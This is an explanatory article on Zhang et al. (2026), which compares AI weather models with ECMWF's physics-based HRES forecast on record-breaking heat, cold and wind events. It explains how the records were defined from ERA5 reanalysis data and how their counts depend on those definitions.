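# The record-breaking weather events used to test AI forecasts in Zhang et al. (2026)

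## Weather models, reanalysis data and why records make a hard test

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, published in *Science Advances* in April 2026, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested artificial intelligence (AI) weather forecasts on record-breaking events from 2018 and 2020. Each event is a moment when the temperature or wind near the ground in one cell of a global grid went beyond every value for that cell and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. There are 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records for 2020, including records from the Siberian heatwave early that year and the United States heatwave in August.

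AI weather models learn from archives of past weather, and the models in the study had learned almost entirely from those same 39 years. Zhang and his co-authors tested whether such a model can forecast a value more extreme than any in its training data for that place and month, or whether its forecasts level off near the old record. Machine-learning researchers call forecasting beyond the training range extrapolation, and neural networks often do it badly. This matters for early warnings because people prepare for the kind of weather they have seen in recent decades, so an event far outside that range tends to do especially large damage.

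### Two ways of making a forecast

A physics-based forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the whole atmosphere, called an analysis. Because stations and satellites leave gaps, a forecasting centre makes this estimate by correcting its latest short-range forecast with new observations, a process called data assimilation. A supercomputer then divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and solves the equations of fluid flow and heat on it in short time steps. Simplified formulas represent clouds and other processes too small for the grid, and *Pangu-Weather* (Bi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) lists these formulas among the sources of error in such models.

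The physics-based model in the study is HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Meteorologists have widely regarded it as the best of its kind. In 2018 and 2020 it ran on a grid of about 9 kilometres with 137 vertical levels and produced a single ten-day forecast twice a day. A ten-day run took about an hour on a cluster of 11,664 processor cores, according to *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022). ECMWF merged HRES with another of its forecasts on 12 May 2026, two weeks after the study appeared, and no longer uses the name (ECMWF, 2026).

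An AI model of the kind tested here is fitted to past weather and contains no equations of motion. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, is a neural network, a very large formula with 36.7 million adjustable numbers. Its developers fed it past states of the atmosphere and adjusted the numbers until its output came close to the states that followed. The finished model takes in the current weather and the weather six hours earlier, and predicts the weather six hours ahead. To forecast further ahead, the user feeds the output back in. A ten-day forecast takes 40 such steps and less than a minute on a single specialised chip.

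Errors build up when a model uses its own output as input, and the other two AI models in the study deal with this in different ways. Pangu-Weather, which Bi and colleagues developed at Huawei Cloud, has four networks that forecast 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead. It combines them to take as few steps as possible, so a seven-day forecast takes seven 24-hour steps instead of 168 one-hour steps. FuXi, from Fudan University in Shanghai, moves in six-hour steps like GraphCast, but Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tuned one network for the first five days, another for days five to ten and a third for days ten to fifteen.

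These models still depend on physics-based systems, because each forecast starts from an analysis produced by data assimilation with a physics-based model. Lam and colleagues gave this as part of the reason their approach should not be regarded as a replacement for traditional forecasting. Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher at Uppsala University who was not involved in the study, told the climate news site Carbon Brief that the three models are an "older generation" (Tandon, 2026, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*).

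Any comparison of forecasts has to fix the lead time, which is the time between the start of a forecast and the moment it describes. A forecast that starts from conditions at midnight on 1 January and describes midnight on 3 January has a lead time of two days. Errors generally increase with lead time because small mistakes in the starting state spread and grow.

HRES, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi all issue deterministic forecasts, which give one value for each place and time. An ensemble forecast is a set of forecasts that together show how likely different outcomes are. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble has 50 members with slightly altered starting states and model physics, plus one unaltered control run. If 10 of the 50 altered members show a record at some location, a forecaster can read that as a chance of roughly 20 percent. HRES has merged with the control run, and the ECMWF user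 guide page *Medium Range Ensemble* now lists the name HRES as obsolete.

A single value can stand for different things, however. HRES follows one physically possible course of the weather. GraphCast's developers trained it to make the average squared error as small as possible, and that goal favours a different kind of answer. For an uncertain outcome X and a forecast f, the expected squared error is

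E[(X − f)²] = Var(X) + (E[X] − f)².

The first term, the variance of X, does not depend on the forecast. The second is zero when f equals the mean of X. Suppose an afternoon is equally likely to reach 30 or 40 degrees. A forecast of 35 has an expected squared error of 25, while a forecast of either 30 or 40 has one of 50. Training therefore pushes the model towards 35, a temperature that will not occur. Lam and colleagues saw this effect in their own model, GraphCast. Its maps grow blurrier at longer lead times because it smooths out details it cannot predict, while those of HRES do not.

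### ERA5, HRES-fc0 and WeatherBench 2

These AI models learned from ERA5, ECMWF's fifth-generation reanalysis. A reanalysis reconstructs past weather on a regular grid by applying one modern forecasting system to decades of old observations. ECMWF's *Fact sheet* calls the result "maps without gaps". ERA5 gives hourly values from January 1940 onwards on a grid of about 31 kilometres. The AI models use it at a spacing of 0.25 degrees, about 28 kilometres at the equator.

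ERA5 supplied the training data for the AI models in the study, and it also defines the old records and most of the new ones. A record in the set is therefore a reconstructed value, which may differ from what a thermometer on the spot would have measured. ERA5 is also more accurate for some variables than for others. Zhang and colleagues left out rainfall because ERA5's rainfall data have large regional biases.

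HRES forecasts start from ECMWF's operational analysis, which differs slightly from ERA5, so scoring them against ERA5 would show an error at lead time zero, before HRES had forecast anything. Lam and colleagues therefore built HRES-fc0, a dataset made up of the first time step of every HRES forecast. A two-day HRES forecast is compared with the starting state of the HRES run that begins two days later. Zhang's team followed this convention, scoring the standard AI models against ERA5 and HRES against HRES-fc0. They also used HRES-fc0 to score "operational" versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, which start from the same analysis as HRES.

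The two reference datasets include different amounts of later data. For midnight and noon in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), ERA5 draws on observations from up to nine hours later, and HRES-fc0 on observations from up to three hours later. An AI forecast that starts from ERA5 at those times therefore has a small advantage that no forecaster could have in real time. *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023) reports that this changed GraphCast's error by up to 5 percent. Zhang et al. (2026) used these starting times, so the mismatch worked against HRES.

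The study did not need to run any weather models because it could use WeatherBench 2, a public archive that Google built with ECMWF. The archive supplies ERA5, the HRES forecasts and their starting states, ECMWF's ensemble, stored forecasts from a range of AI models, and code for computing scores. This limited the study to the years available in the archive, which had GraphCast forecasts only for 2018 and 2020 and FuXi forecasts only for 2020. The stored GraphCast forecasts for 2020 come from a version trained on data up to 2019, two years past the end of the baseline period. Its training data therefore included any records set in 2018 or 2019, which if anything should have helped it.

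### What earlier tests left open

AI models had overtaken HRES on the usual scores before the record set existed. Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES on 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time, and GraphCast had the smaller error on 90 percent of them. They used the root mean square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared forecast error over all places and times.

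Rare events barely affect a model's overall root-mean-square error (RMSE). The study covers 244,450 land cells at two times a day, or about 179 million values for 2020. About one in 1,100 of these is a heat record. Even if a model's squared error were ten times as large on heat records as elsewhere, its overall RMSE would rise by less than half a percent. A model could therefore forecast every record badly and still rank first. The standard WeatherBench 2 scores can hide more of this error because they first average all data onto 1.5-degree cells, each covering 36 of the original cells, which shrinks sharp local peaks.

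Researchers studying extremes usually set a threshold and scored only the values beyond it. To have enough cases, they often chose one that is not very extreme, such as the 95th percentile, which 5 percent of the data exceed. At two values a day, a typical location passes its own 95th percentile about 37 times a year, so 39 years of training data contain hundreds of comparable cases there. Lam and colleagues looked at rarer cases, the hottest 2 percent of values for the location, month and time of day. GraphCast was better than HRES at identifying such heat five and ten days ahead but worse at 12 hours. The pattern was generally similar for the top 0.5 percent.

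Records lie well beyond even the threshold for the top 0.5 percent. The old January record for a cell is the highest of 4,836 values (four a day, 31 days, 39 years), whereas 24 of those values fall in the top 0.5 percent. A good result at the percentile thresholds is therefore some evidence of how a model handles familiar hot days, but not of how it handles temperatures above the old record.

Case studies of single disasters have tested AI models on unprecedented weather, with mixed results. The models tracked tropical cyclones more accurately than physics-based models but tended to underestimate the strength of the most intense ones. Zhang and colleagues recounted in a May 2026 conference talk that AI models forecast the 2021 North American winter storm well but did worse than HRES on that year's Pacific Northwest heatwave. GraphCast predicted the unprecedented 2024 rain in Dubai well, possibly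 because it had learned from similar weather in other regions.

Cases like these are hard to generalise from because each event has its own causes and each study tested its own selection of models. A single year of data may not be enough either. Rasp and colleagues considered one year sufficient for most of their scores but warned that extremes such as heatwaves and hurricanes need larger samples. Zhang et al. get a larger sample by treating every grid cell and calendar month separately, which yields tens of thousands of events of each type from one year. But a single heatwave can be counted many times, in neighbouring cells and on successive days, so there are far fewer independent weather events than the totals suggest.

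### Publication and main finding

The study first appeared on 21 August 2025 as a preprint with the same main result, titled *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025). They submitted it to *Science Advances* on 8 September 2025, and the journal published it on 29 April 2026 with "Numerical models" in the title changed to "Physics-based models". The new wording is clearer because AI models are numerical too. Bi and colleagues had noted in a footnote that "numerical weather prediction", taken literally, covers both kinds.

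HRES made smaller errors than all the AI models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind at nearly every lead time, although most of those models beat it when scored on all weather. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated their intensity, and the underestimate grew with the margin by which an event exceeded the old record. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) dispute the interpretation of these results in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*. They argue that it is unfair to compare an estimated mean with a single run of a physical model, and that AI ensembles forecast record heat better than ECMWF's ensemble.

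## How the record-breaking events were identified

To build the record set, Zhang and colleagues first found the most extreme value in ERA5 for each grid cell and calendar month over 1979–2017. They then selected every value from a test year, 2018 or 2020, that went beyond the earlier extreme for the same cell and month. This selection doesn't use forecasts, so the main set depends only on ERA5 and on a few choices about variables, places and times.

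### Grid and variables

ERA5's 0.25-degree grid has 721 rows from pole to pole and 1,440 columns around the globe, or 1,038,240 cells. Each cell is about 28 kilometres from north to south, but cells get narrower towards the poles, from 28 kilometres wide at the equator to 22 in central California and 14 at 60 degrees north. ERA5 gives one value per cell, so a hot spot or a burst of wind much smaller than the cell may not show up.

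The study uses the air temperature two metres above the ground (2-metre temperature) and the wind speed ten metres above the ground (10-metre wind speed). Heat and cold records both come from the temperature, while wind records include only unusually high speeds. Wind data usually come as an east–west part u and a north–south part v, and the speed is √(u² + v²). Both variables describe a single moment, so a "heat record" in the set is not a record for the highest temperature of the day.

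According to Google Research's *FAQ* for WeatherBench 2, reanalyses give reasonable estimates of temperature and wind near the ground, although they can differ more from weather station measurements in mountainous areas. Rainfall is much harder to estimate, and ERA5 does not take in rain measurements directly, so its rainfall values lean towards what ECMWF's forecast model produces in a given weather situation. Google Research therefore advises against using reanalysis data to judge rainfall forecasts.

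Zhang and colleagues left out rainfall partly because ERA5's rainfall values depend heavily on grid resolution, and Lam and colleagues had already excluded it from their main comparison of GraphCast and HRES. A rainfall "record" in ERA5 could be an error in the reanalysis. The omission matters because heavy rain causes floods. Kyle Hilburn, a research scientist at Colorado State University, told Tandon that extreme rainfall was an "important" area for future research.

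### Land cells outside Antarctica

ERA5 includes a land–sea mask, a map of how much of each grid cell is land. Following ECMWF's convention, Zhang and colleagues kept only cells with more than 50 percent land. They therefore excluded winds over the open ocean, including those of hurricanes that had not reached land.

The team also removed everything south of 60 degrees south, because some of the AI models behaved strangely over Antarctica. This probably left out some large errors by those models, so it is unlikely to explain why they did worse than HRES. The remaining 244,450 cells make up a little under a quarter of the grid.

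### The old record for each cell and month

The study takes four of ERA5's hourly values a day, at 00, 06, 12 and 18 UTC. From the start of 1979 to the end of 2017 that gives 56,980 values per cell for each variable, or about 13.9 billion for all the land cells together. Equation 1 of the paper reduces the values for each cell to one old record per calendar month. In slightly simpler notation, it is

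r(s, m) = max { x(s, t) : t ∈ T_train and t ∈ m }. (1)

The expression in braces means "all values x(s, t) for which the time t lies in the baseline period and in month m". The symbols have these meanings:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | The variable, either 2-metre temperature or 10-metre wind speed |
| s | One grid cell |
| t | One moment, such as 12 UTC on 3 August 1998 |
| m | A calendar month, from January to December |
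| T_train | All the baseline times: four a day from 1979 to 2017 |
| x(s, t) | The ERA5 value of the variable in cell s at time t |
| r(s, m) | The old record for cell s in month m |

For cold records, the equation uses the minimum instead of the maximum. It gives 8,800,200 old records, one for each combination of record type (three), month (twelve) and cell (244,450).

For August, as for January, r(s, m) is the highest of 4,836 values. These values cover all four times of day, so nights have no separate record. A pre-dawn August temperature counts as a heat record only if it is higher than every August temperature in the baseline, including those from afternoons. In most places, heat records therefore come from the warm part of the day and cold records from the cold part.

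The equation also pools all the days of a month. Late May is usually warmer than early May in the northern hemisphere, so a May heat record there is more likely towards the end of the month. A hot afternoon on 1 June has to beat the June record, which was probably set later in the month in a previous year.

Heat records are relative to the place and the month. A January afternoon in Siberia can set one while the temperature is still well below freezing, so a heat record does not necessarily mean dangerous heat. The study used monthly records, which bring in events from every season. With a single record for the whole year, nearly all heat records would have come from the hottest season.

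These records are also not necessarily all-time records, because the baseline leaves out some years and some hours of the day. A cell may have been hotter in 1950, or at 22 UTC on some day in 1995, than its previous record in the study.

### Why the baseline ends in 2017

The baseline is 1979–2017 for both test years. If it ran to 2020, r(s, m) would be the maximum of values that include 2020's own, so no 2020 value could exceed it and the set for that year would be empty.

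A baseline ending in 2019 would have worked for the 2020 test, but it would have fitted the purpose less well. Pangu-Weather and FuXi learned from ERA5 data up to 2017. A temperature in 2020 can therefore lie above everything they had learned from at that place and month, even if 2018 or 2019 was hotter still. (The 2020 version of GraphCast, trained on data up to 2019, is an exception.)

The baseline includes several well-known disasters that Zhang and colleagues mention in their introduction: the European heatwave of 2003, the Russian heatwave of 2010 and the winter storms Lothar (1999) and Kyrill (2007). None of these can be an event in the set, but they make some of the records harder to beat. If a cell in western Russia had its highest July temperature in 2010, only a hotter July value counts as a new record there.

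### Comparing the test year with the old records

Equation 2 defines the set of record-breaking events, R:

R = { (s, t) ∈ G × T_test : x(s, t) > r(s, m(t)) }. (2)

G is the set of 244,450 land cells, and T_test is the set of test times, two a day for one year. G × T_test is every pairing of a cell with a test time. The month that contains time t is m(t), so the equation compares an August value with the August record. A pair (s, t) belongs to R if its value is strictly greater than the old record, so a tie does not count. For cold records, the value must be lower than the old minimum.

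Each member of R is one record-breaking event, in one cell at one time. The record exceedance is the margin x(s, t) − r(s, m(t)). For cold records the subtraction is reversed, so the exceedance is always positive.

Zhang and colleagues did not update the records after 2017, even when later weather broke them, because the AI models do not learn from new weather while they are in use. If a heatwave in July 2018 broke the record in some cell, for example, it would not be in Pangu-Weather's training data. A slightly weaker heatwave in July 2020 that also beat the old record would still be outside the range of that data for that cell and month.

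A 2020 value can therefore count as record-breaking even if the same cell was hotter in 2018 or 2019. Within one heatwave, every day above the old record counts, including days cooler than the day before. The rule suits a test of whether a model can forecast values outside its training range, but it gives higher totals than counting only values that beat all earlier ones.

The El Niño–Southern Oscillation, an irregular swing between warm and cool conditions in the tropical Pacific, strongly affects temperature records, particularly in the tropics. The Pacific happened to go from the cool phase, La Niña, to the warm phase, El Niño, in the first test year, 2018, and from warm to cool in the second, 2020. If the models rank the same in both years, the ranking is less likely to depend on one state of the Pacific.

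### Why the test uses only 00 and 12 UTC

The old records come from four times a day, but the test values come only from 00 and 12 UTC, partly because all the AI forecasts in WeatherBench 2 start at those times. ECMWF also started HRES at 06 and 18 UTC, but Google Research notes that those runs covered only 3.75 days instead of ten.

The start times alone would not rule out 06 and 18 UTC, because forecasts that start at midnight also give values for those hours. The other reason for excluding them is that ERA5's observation window is positioned differently around 06 and 18 UTC than around 00 and 12 UTC, while HRES-fc0's window always covers three hours on either side.

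| Time of the ERA5 field | Observations used by ERA5 | Observations used by HRES-fc0 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 UTC | 21 to 09 UTC | 21 to 03 UTC |
| 06 UTC | 21 to 09 UTC | 03 to 09 UTC |
| 12 UTC | 09 to 21 UTC | 09 to 15 UTC |
| 18 UTC | 09 to 21 UTC | 15 to 21 UTC |

ERA5's fields for 00 and 06 UTC thus draw on the same twelve hours of observations. An AI model that starts from the 00 UTC field and forecasts the weather at 06 UTC has an easier task than in a real forecast, because its starting field already reflects the observations used to produce the field it is checked against. HRES would not have this advantage, since its observation windows for the two times do not overlap.

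Zhang and colleagues followed Lam and colleagues in using only lead times that are multiples of 12 hours. Forecasts that start at 00 or 12 UTC then also end at one of those times, and for both times ERA5 includes observations from up to nine hours later. The AI models still have a small advantage at the start, but the reference data are consistent across lead times.

The restriction to midnight and noon UTC leaves parts of the map, such as South America and Australia, with few records or none. These times fall at different local hours around the world, and where neither is close to the hottest part of the day, few temperatures can beat a record set in the afternoon.

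### A worked example from California

To illustrate the definition, Zhang and colleagues plot 2020 temperatures for a cell at 37.5°N, 121°W, in California's San Joaquin Valley. Some August temperatures there exceeded the previous August record. Their preprint uses a cell in Arizona instead.

This example uses invented round numbers for a cell like the Californian one. Suppose the highest of its 4,836 August temperatures from 1979 to 2017 is 41.0 °C, so r(s, August) = 41.0 °C. California is seven hours behind UTC in summer, so 00 UTC is 5 pm the previous day and 12 UTC is 5 am.

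| Time in UTC | Local time | ERA5 temperature | Difference from the old record | Record-breaking event? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 August, 00:00 | 15 August, 5 pm | 40.6 °C | −0.4 K | No |
| 16 August, 12:00 | 16 August, 5 am | 24.0 °C | −17.0 K | No |
| 17 August, 00:00 | 16 August, 5 pm | 42.5 °C | +1.5 K | Yes |
| 17 August, 12:00 | 17 August, 5 am | 25.2 °C | −15.8 K | No |
| 18 August, 00:00 | 17 August, 5 pm | 41.7 °C | +0.7 K | Yes |

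(A difference of one kelvin, K, equals a difference of one degree Celsius.) The cell contributes two events. The temperature of 41.7 °C counts even though the cell was hotter the day before, because it is still compared with the old record of 41.0 °C. The 5 am temperatures have no realistic chance of setting heat records, even on the warmest nights.

An event at time t is matched with the forecast that started at t − τ, where τ is the lead time. For example, the two-day forecast for 00 UTC on 17 August started at 00 UTC on 15 August. If an AI model's forecast from that time is 40.8 °C, its error is 40.8 − 42.5 = −1.7 K. The forecast is also below 41.0 °C, so the model did not forecast a record.

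If the model had forecast the old record, 41.0 °C, its error would have been −1.5 K, the same size as the record exceedance. A model that could not forecast temperatures above the old record would miss every new record by at least the exceedance. This is why Zhang and colleagues later plot forecast errors against the exceedance to look for such a limit.

ERA5 determines which events belong to the main set, but HRES forecasts are still compared with HRES-fc0, as Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) note in the conference poster *Numerical Models Still Outperform AI models in Forecasting Record-breaking Events*. For example, an HRES forecast of 41.9 °C has an error of −0.3 K if HRES-fc0 gives 42.2 °C for the same cell and time. For the operational versions of the AI models, the team made a separate list of events in which HRES-fc0 exceeds the old ERA5 record.

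A single model can have 20 forecasts of the same event, one for every 12 hours of lead time up to ten days. Events at the start of the year have fewer, because the forecasts must also have started within the test year. For example, an event on 5 January 2020 has a two-day forecast in the comparison but no ten-day forecast, which would have started in December 2019.

### The counts for 2020

The 244,450 cells and the 732 test times of 2020 give 178,937,400 cases in which a record of each type could have occurred.

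| Type of record | Events in 2020 | Share of all cases | Average per land cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 162,751 | 0.091% | 0.67 |
| Cold | 32,991 | 0.018% | 0.13 |
| Wind | 53,345 | 0.030% | 0.22 |

There are nearly five heat records for every cold record. The two numbers would normally be much closer in a stable climate, so the imbalance fits a warming world in which 2020 was hotter than most baseline years. Because the baseline is fixed, later test years will tend to contain even more heat records. Other reasonable definitions of a record give quite different totals for 2020.

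The records are spread unevenly across the cells, which the averages don't show. Maps in the preprint by Zhang and colleagues show some cells with more than 15 heat records and some with more than 15 cold records. Since there are fewer heat records than cells, at least a third of the cells have no heat record. By the same reasoning, at least 86 percent have no cold record and at least 78 percent have no wind record.

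One heatwave can count as thousands of events. At 60 degrees north, a cell covers about 390 square kilometres, so a heatwave over one million square kilometres covers about 2,600 cells. If all of them are above their old records at ten test times, the heatwave adds about 26,000 events, or roughly a sixth of all the heat records for 2020. The same heatwave near the equator would cover half as many cells, because the cells there are twice as wide. The study's error scores correct for this by weighting each cell by its area, but the counts in the table do not.

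Zhang and colleagues name two heatwaves in the set. The one in Siberia set off severe wildfires, according to Dumé (2026) in *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events*. The 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, which Zhang and colleagues use as an example of a record-breaking disaster, is not in the set because it falls outside the two test years.

The study does not group neighbouring cells or successive days into individual heatwaves, cold spells or storms, so the number of independent weather events in the set is unknown. Zhang and colleagues leave it to future research to find a way to make the events spatially independent.

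### Code, data and reuse

Zhang and colleagues released the code and data for reproducing their analysis on Zenodo, a public archive for research material, as record 18929001. The ERA5 data and the forecasts are in WeatherBench 2. Anyone with enough computing power can therefore rebuild the set of events from equations 1 and 2 or change one of the choices behind it. Processing this much data takes a long time, though, and the researchers told Dumé that this was the hardest part of the study.

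Sebastian Engelke, one of the study's authors, described the method to Tandon as a "protocol" that he hoped other researchers would use on newer models. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has since applied it to test values from 2022. It kept the same variables, monthly records and 1979–2017 baseline, and again used land cells outside Antarctica and forecasts from 00 and 12 UTC. It checks every model against the ECMWF analyses from which all the forecasts start, whereas the main comparison in the original study did not check every model against the same data.

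## How the count depends on the definition and the reference data

Some records would occur by chance even in an unchanging climate, so the 162,751 heat records of 2020 are hard to interpret without knowing roughly how many to expect by chance. Zhang and colleagues don't give that number, but simple probability and the size of their set allow a rough estimate.

### The number of records expected by chance

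If the n baseline values and the one test value for a given cell and calendar month are independent draws from the same distribution, each of the n + 1 values is equally likely to be the highest. The test value therefore breaks the record with a probability of 1/(n + 1). This probability does not depend on the shape of the distribution, so it is the same for heat, cold and wind.

An average month has about 4,750 baseline values, which gives each test value a chance of roughly 1 in 4,750. The expected number of records per cell in 2020 is the sum over the months of test values divided by n + 1:

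7 × 62/4,837 + 4 × 60/4,681 + 58/4,409 ≈ 0.154.

The three terms are for the seven months with 31 days, the four with 30 days, and February. Multiplying by 244,450 cells gives about 37,700 records of each type.

| Type of record | Events in 2020 | Expected by chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 162,751 | 37,700 | 4.3 |
| Cold | 32,991 | 37,700 | 0.9 |
| Wind | 53,345 | 37,700 | 1.4 |

Climate scientists use the same reasoning with one value per year. *Record-breaking extremes in a warming climate* (Fischer, Bador and colleagues, 2025), a review whose lead author also worked on the AI study, uses the rule that year n has a 1/n chance of setting a record in a stable climate. Its "record ratio" is the observed frequency of records divided by this chance. For all-time daily records on land in ERA5, the ratio in 2016–2024 was about 4.1 for heat and about 0.5 for cold. In BEST, a gridded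 dataset of temperature observations, the cold ratio was only about 0.2 in 2014–2022. Records for individual months gave broadly similar results.

The heat ratios of 4.3 and 4.1 are close, but this is partly a coincidence because the two counts work differently. The review counts each year at most once per cell, and each new record becomes the value that later years must beat. Zhang and colleagues count every test time that exceeds the record as it stood in 2017, and they don't update that record. In a stable climate, this would make little difference. A value from 2020 would have to beat 39 earlier years instead of 41, which would raise the chance of a record from 1 in 42 to 1 in 40.

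Warming has a much larger effect. For yearly values that follow a bell curve and have a steady upward trend, Fischer and colleagues give the approximation

P(record) ≈ 1/n + (ν/σ) × (2√π/e²) × √(log(n²/8π)).

Here ν is the warming per year and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the values vary from year to year. With n = 40, the chance of a record is about 0.025 + 0.98 ν/σ. If the hottest value of a month rises by 0.03 K a year, the chance goes up from 2.5 percent to about 4.5 percent when σ is 1.5 K, and to about 8.4 percent when σ is 0.5 K. This is why heat records have increased most in the tropics, where temperatures vary little, even though the far north has warmed faster.

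### Hot spells and storms

The estimate of 37,700 is probably too low, because weather values are not independent. One hot afternoon tends to follow another. As an extreme case, suppose temperatures came in runs of four identical values. The baseline would contain a quarter as many independent values, so each new value would be about four times as likely to beat the baseline maximum, and the expected number of records would be about four times as large. These records would be clustered in a small number of hot spells.

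Actual weather is less repetitive than that, and the size of the effect in the record set is unknown. But the effect means that heat records exceed chance by less than a factor of 4.3, and that the shortage of cold records is larger than it appears. If clustering doubled the chance level, for example, the ratios would be 2.2 for heat, 0.4 for cold and 0.7 for wind. The table is therefore not evidence that record winds have become more common.

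One storm can break records in thousands of neighbouring cells. This clustering can push a single year's total far above or below the long-run average, but it doesn't change the average itself. One stormy winter could account for the extra wind records of 2020.

The number of heat records per cold record is a steadier measure, because clustering inflates both counts. This ratio should be close to 1 in a stable climate, but it is 4.9 in the 2020 set. Fischer and colleagues report ratios of about 2 for the United States in the early 2000s and about 4 for Europe in 2010, although these come from different kinds of records. They also note that warming is easier to detect in this ratio than in heat or cold records alone, because warming increases heat records and reduces cold records.

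### Why some regions have almost no records

Zhang and colleagues found few or no records in South America, Southeast Asia and Australia because of the test hours. The table gives the approximate local solar time of each reading at five longitudes.

| Longitude | 00 UTC (tested) | 06 UTC (not tested) | 12 UTC (tested) | 18 UTC (not tested) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60°W, central South America | 8 pm | 2 am | 8 am | 2 pm |
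| 105°E, Southeast Asia | 7 am | 1 pm | 7 pm | 1 am |
| 135°E, central Australia | 9 am | 3 pm | 9 pm | 3 am |
| 45°E, the Middle East | 3 am | 9 am | 3 pm | 9 pm |
| 120°W, California | 4 pm | 10 pm | 4 am | 10 am |

In central Australia, the old heat record almost always comes from the 3 pm reading, but the test values come from 9 am and 9 pm. To break the record, a morning would have to be hotter than every afternoon of that month in 39 years. In the Middle East and California, one of the two test times falls in the hottest part of the day.

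The daily cycle can have a large effect on the number of records expected by chance at a given longitude. If only the afternoon reading could ever be the highest of the month, a 31-day month would have 1,209 relevant baseline values. If the afternoon is a test time, each of the 31 test values then has a 1 in 1,210 chance of being a record. That gives 0.026 expected records, twice the 0.013 for the same month when all hours are alike. If the afternoon is not a test time, the expected number is practically zero. The daily cycle therefore shifts records from some longitudes to others and has less effect on the worldwide total.

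By this reasoning, heat records should be most common between 0 and 90°E, which includes most of Europe and Africa and much of Asia, and between 90 and 180°W, which includes western North America. Eastern North America and eastern China lie outside these ranges, yet Zhang and colleagues don't list them among the nearly empty regions. This is probably because outside the tropics, particularly in winter, the arrival of a warm air mass can affect the temperature more than the time of day does, so a night can be warmer than all earlier afternoons of the month.

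Zhang and colleagues checked the explanation by looking at records at 06 and 18 UTC. They used the same forecasts, which start at midnight or noon UTC, but at lead times of 6 hours, 18 hours and so on. More records then appeared in South America, Southeast Asia and Australia. The gaps in the main set therefore come largely from the sampling hours and are a poor guide to how much unusual heat those regions had in 2020.

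Two of the three large areas of tropical land have almost no heat records in the set, so most of the tropical heat records probably come from Africa. A score for the tropics would then mostly measure how well a model forecasts heat in Africa.

### Records from a 31-day window

Calendar months divide the year somewhat arbitrarily. As an alternative, Zhang and colleagues compared each day with a 31-day window centred on it. The old record for 31 May, for example, comes from the days between 16 May and 15 June in 1979–2017.

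This definition gives 90,471 heat records and 18,054 cold records for 2020, a little over half as many as the monthly definition. About 70 percent of them also break the monthly record. If that share applies to heat alone, roughly 63,000 heat records meet both definitions, about 99,000 meet only the monthly one, and about 27,000 meet only this one.

The drop is due to the seasons rather than the sample size. A 31-day window contains exactly as many baseline values as January or May, and the simple calculation gives almost the same chance level, about 37,000.

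Suppose the normal temperature rises by 0.2 K a day in spring, or 6 K between 1 and 31 May. The monthly definition compares days at the end of May mainly with days that are normally about as warm, but it compares 1 May with days that are normally up to about 6 K warmer. The running window compares every day with days that are normally up to about 3 K warmer. Temperatures become rare quickly as they rise further above normal, so the few days at the end of May produce more records under the monthly definition than the whole month does with the running window.

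In autumn, the warmer days are at the other end of the window, but the result is the same. For cold records, the window always extends to days that are normally colder. The two definitions give similar chances of a record only around the warmest and coldest weeks of the year, when the normal temperature hardly changes.

The running window also adds records that the monthly definition excludes. An unusually hot 1 May, for example, has to beat only the days up to 16 May, not those at the end of the month.

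Brunner and Voigt (2024), in *Pitfalls in diagnosing temperature extremes*, describe the same problem in studies that define extreme heat by a percentile. They found that running windows mix the normal seasonal cycle into the threshold, which can make studies greatly underestimate how often extremes occur. The size of the error depends on the region, period and dataset. The same mechanism applies to any high threshold taken from a running window, though Brunner and Voigt did not study records.

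So the smaller total does not mean that half of the monthly records were spurious. The ratio of heat to cold records is also nearly the same under both definitions, at 5.0 with the running window and 4.9 with calendar months.

### One record per cell and month

Because one hot spell can count as several events, Zhang and colleagues also made a third version of the set, which keeps only the event with the largest exceedance for each cell and month. In the invented Californian example, with 42.5 °C on one afternoon and 41.7 °C on the next, only the 42.5 °C event would remain.

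This version is closer to the 1/n rule that Fischer and colleagues use, because it counts at most one record of each type per cell per month. In a stable climate, the test month would have at most a 1 in 40 chance of beating the 39 earlier ones, however strongly hot days cluster. The chance is lower where the two test times miss the warmest hours. The expected total is at most 244,450 × 12/40, or about 73,000 events of each type.

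Some repeated counting remains. A heatwave that lasts from 30 June to 2 July can still count as two events in one cell, and one that covers 2,600 cells still counts as at least 2,600 events. The selection also favours large exceedances, so the remaining events are on average harder to forecast than those in the full set. HRES still had smaller errors than the AI models at almost all lead times, as it did with the running window and the extra hours.

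### Records in the HRES-fc0 data

The choice of reference data changes the counts more than any of these definitions does. The second list of events, made from HRES-fc0 for the operational AI models, uses the same earlier records, cells and test times as the main set and differs only in the 2020 values.

| Type of record | ERA5 | HRES-fc0 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 162,751 | 170,136 | 1.05 times |
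| Cold | 32,991 | 109,155 | 3.3 times |
| Wind | 53,345 | 338,235 | 6.3 times |

Both datasets describe the same weather, so the extra records come from differences between the datasets. The number of heat records per cold record falls from 4.9 to 1.6, which, taken at face value, would suggest a far weaker warming signal. Fischer and colleagues stress that record statistics need long and consistent data. The second list is not consistent, because it compares new values from one system with old records from another.

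Zhang and colleagues suggest the finer grid of HRES as a possible reason for the increase. ERA5's coarser grid weakens narrow bands of strong wind, while HRES can keep more of their strength. HRES also has sharper ridges and coastlines, where the wind is often stronger than over ERA5's smoother terrain. Temperature usually changes more gradually from place to place, which would explain why the number of heat records hardly grew.

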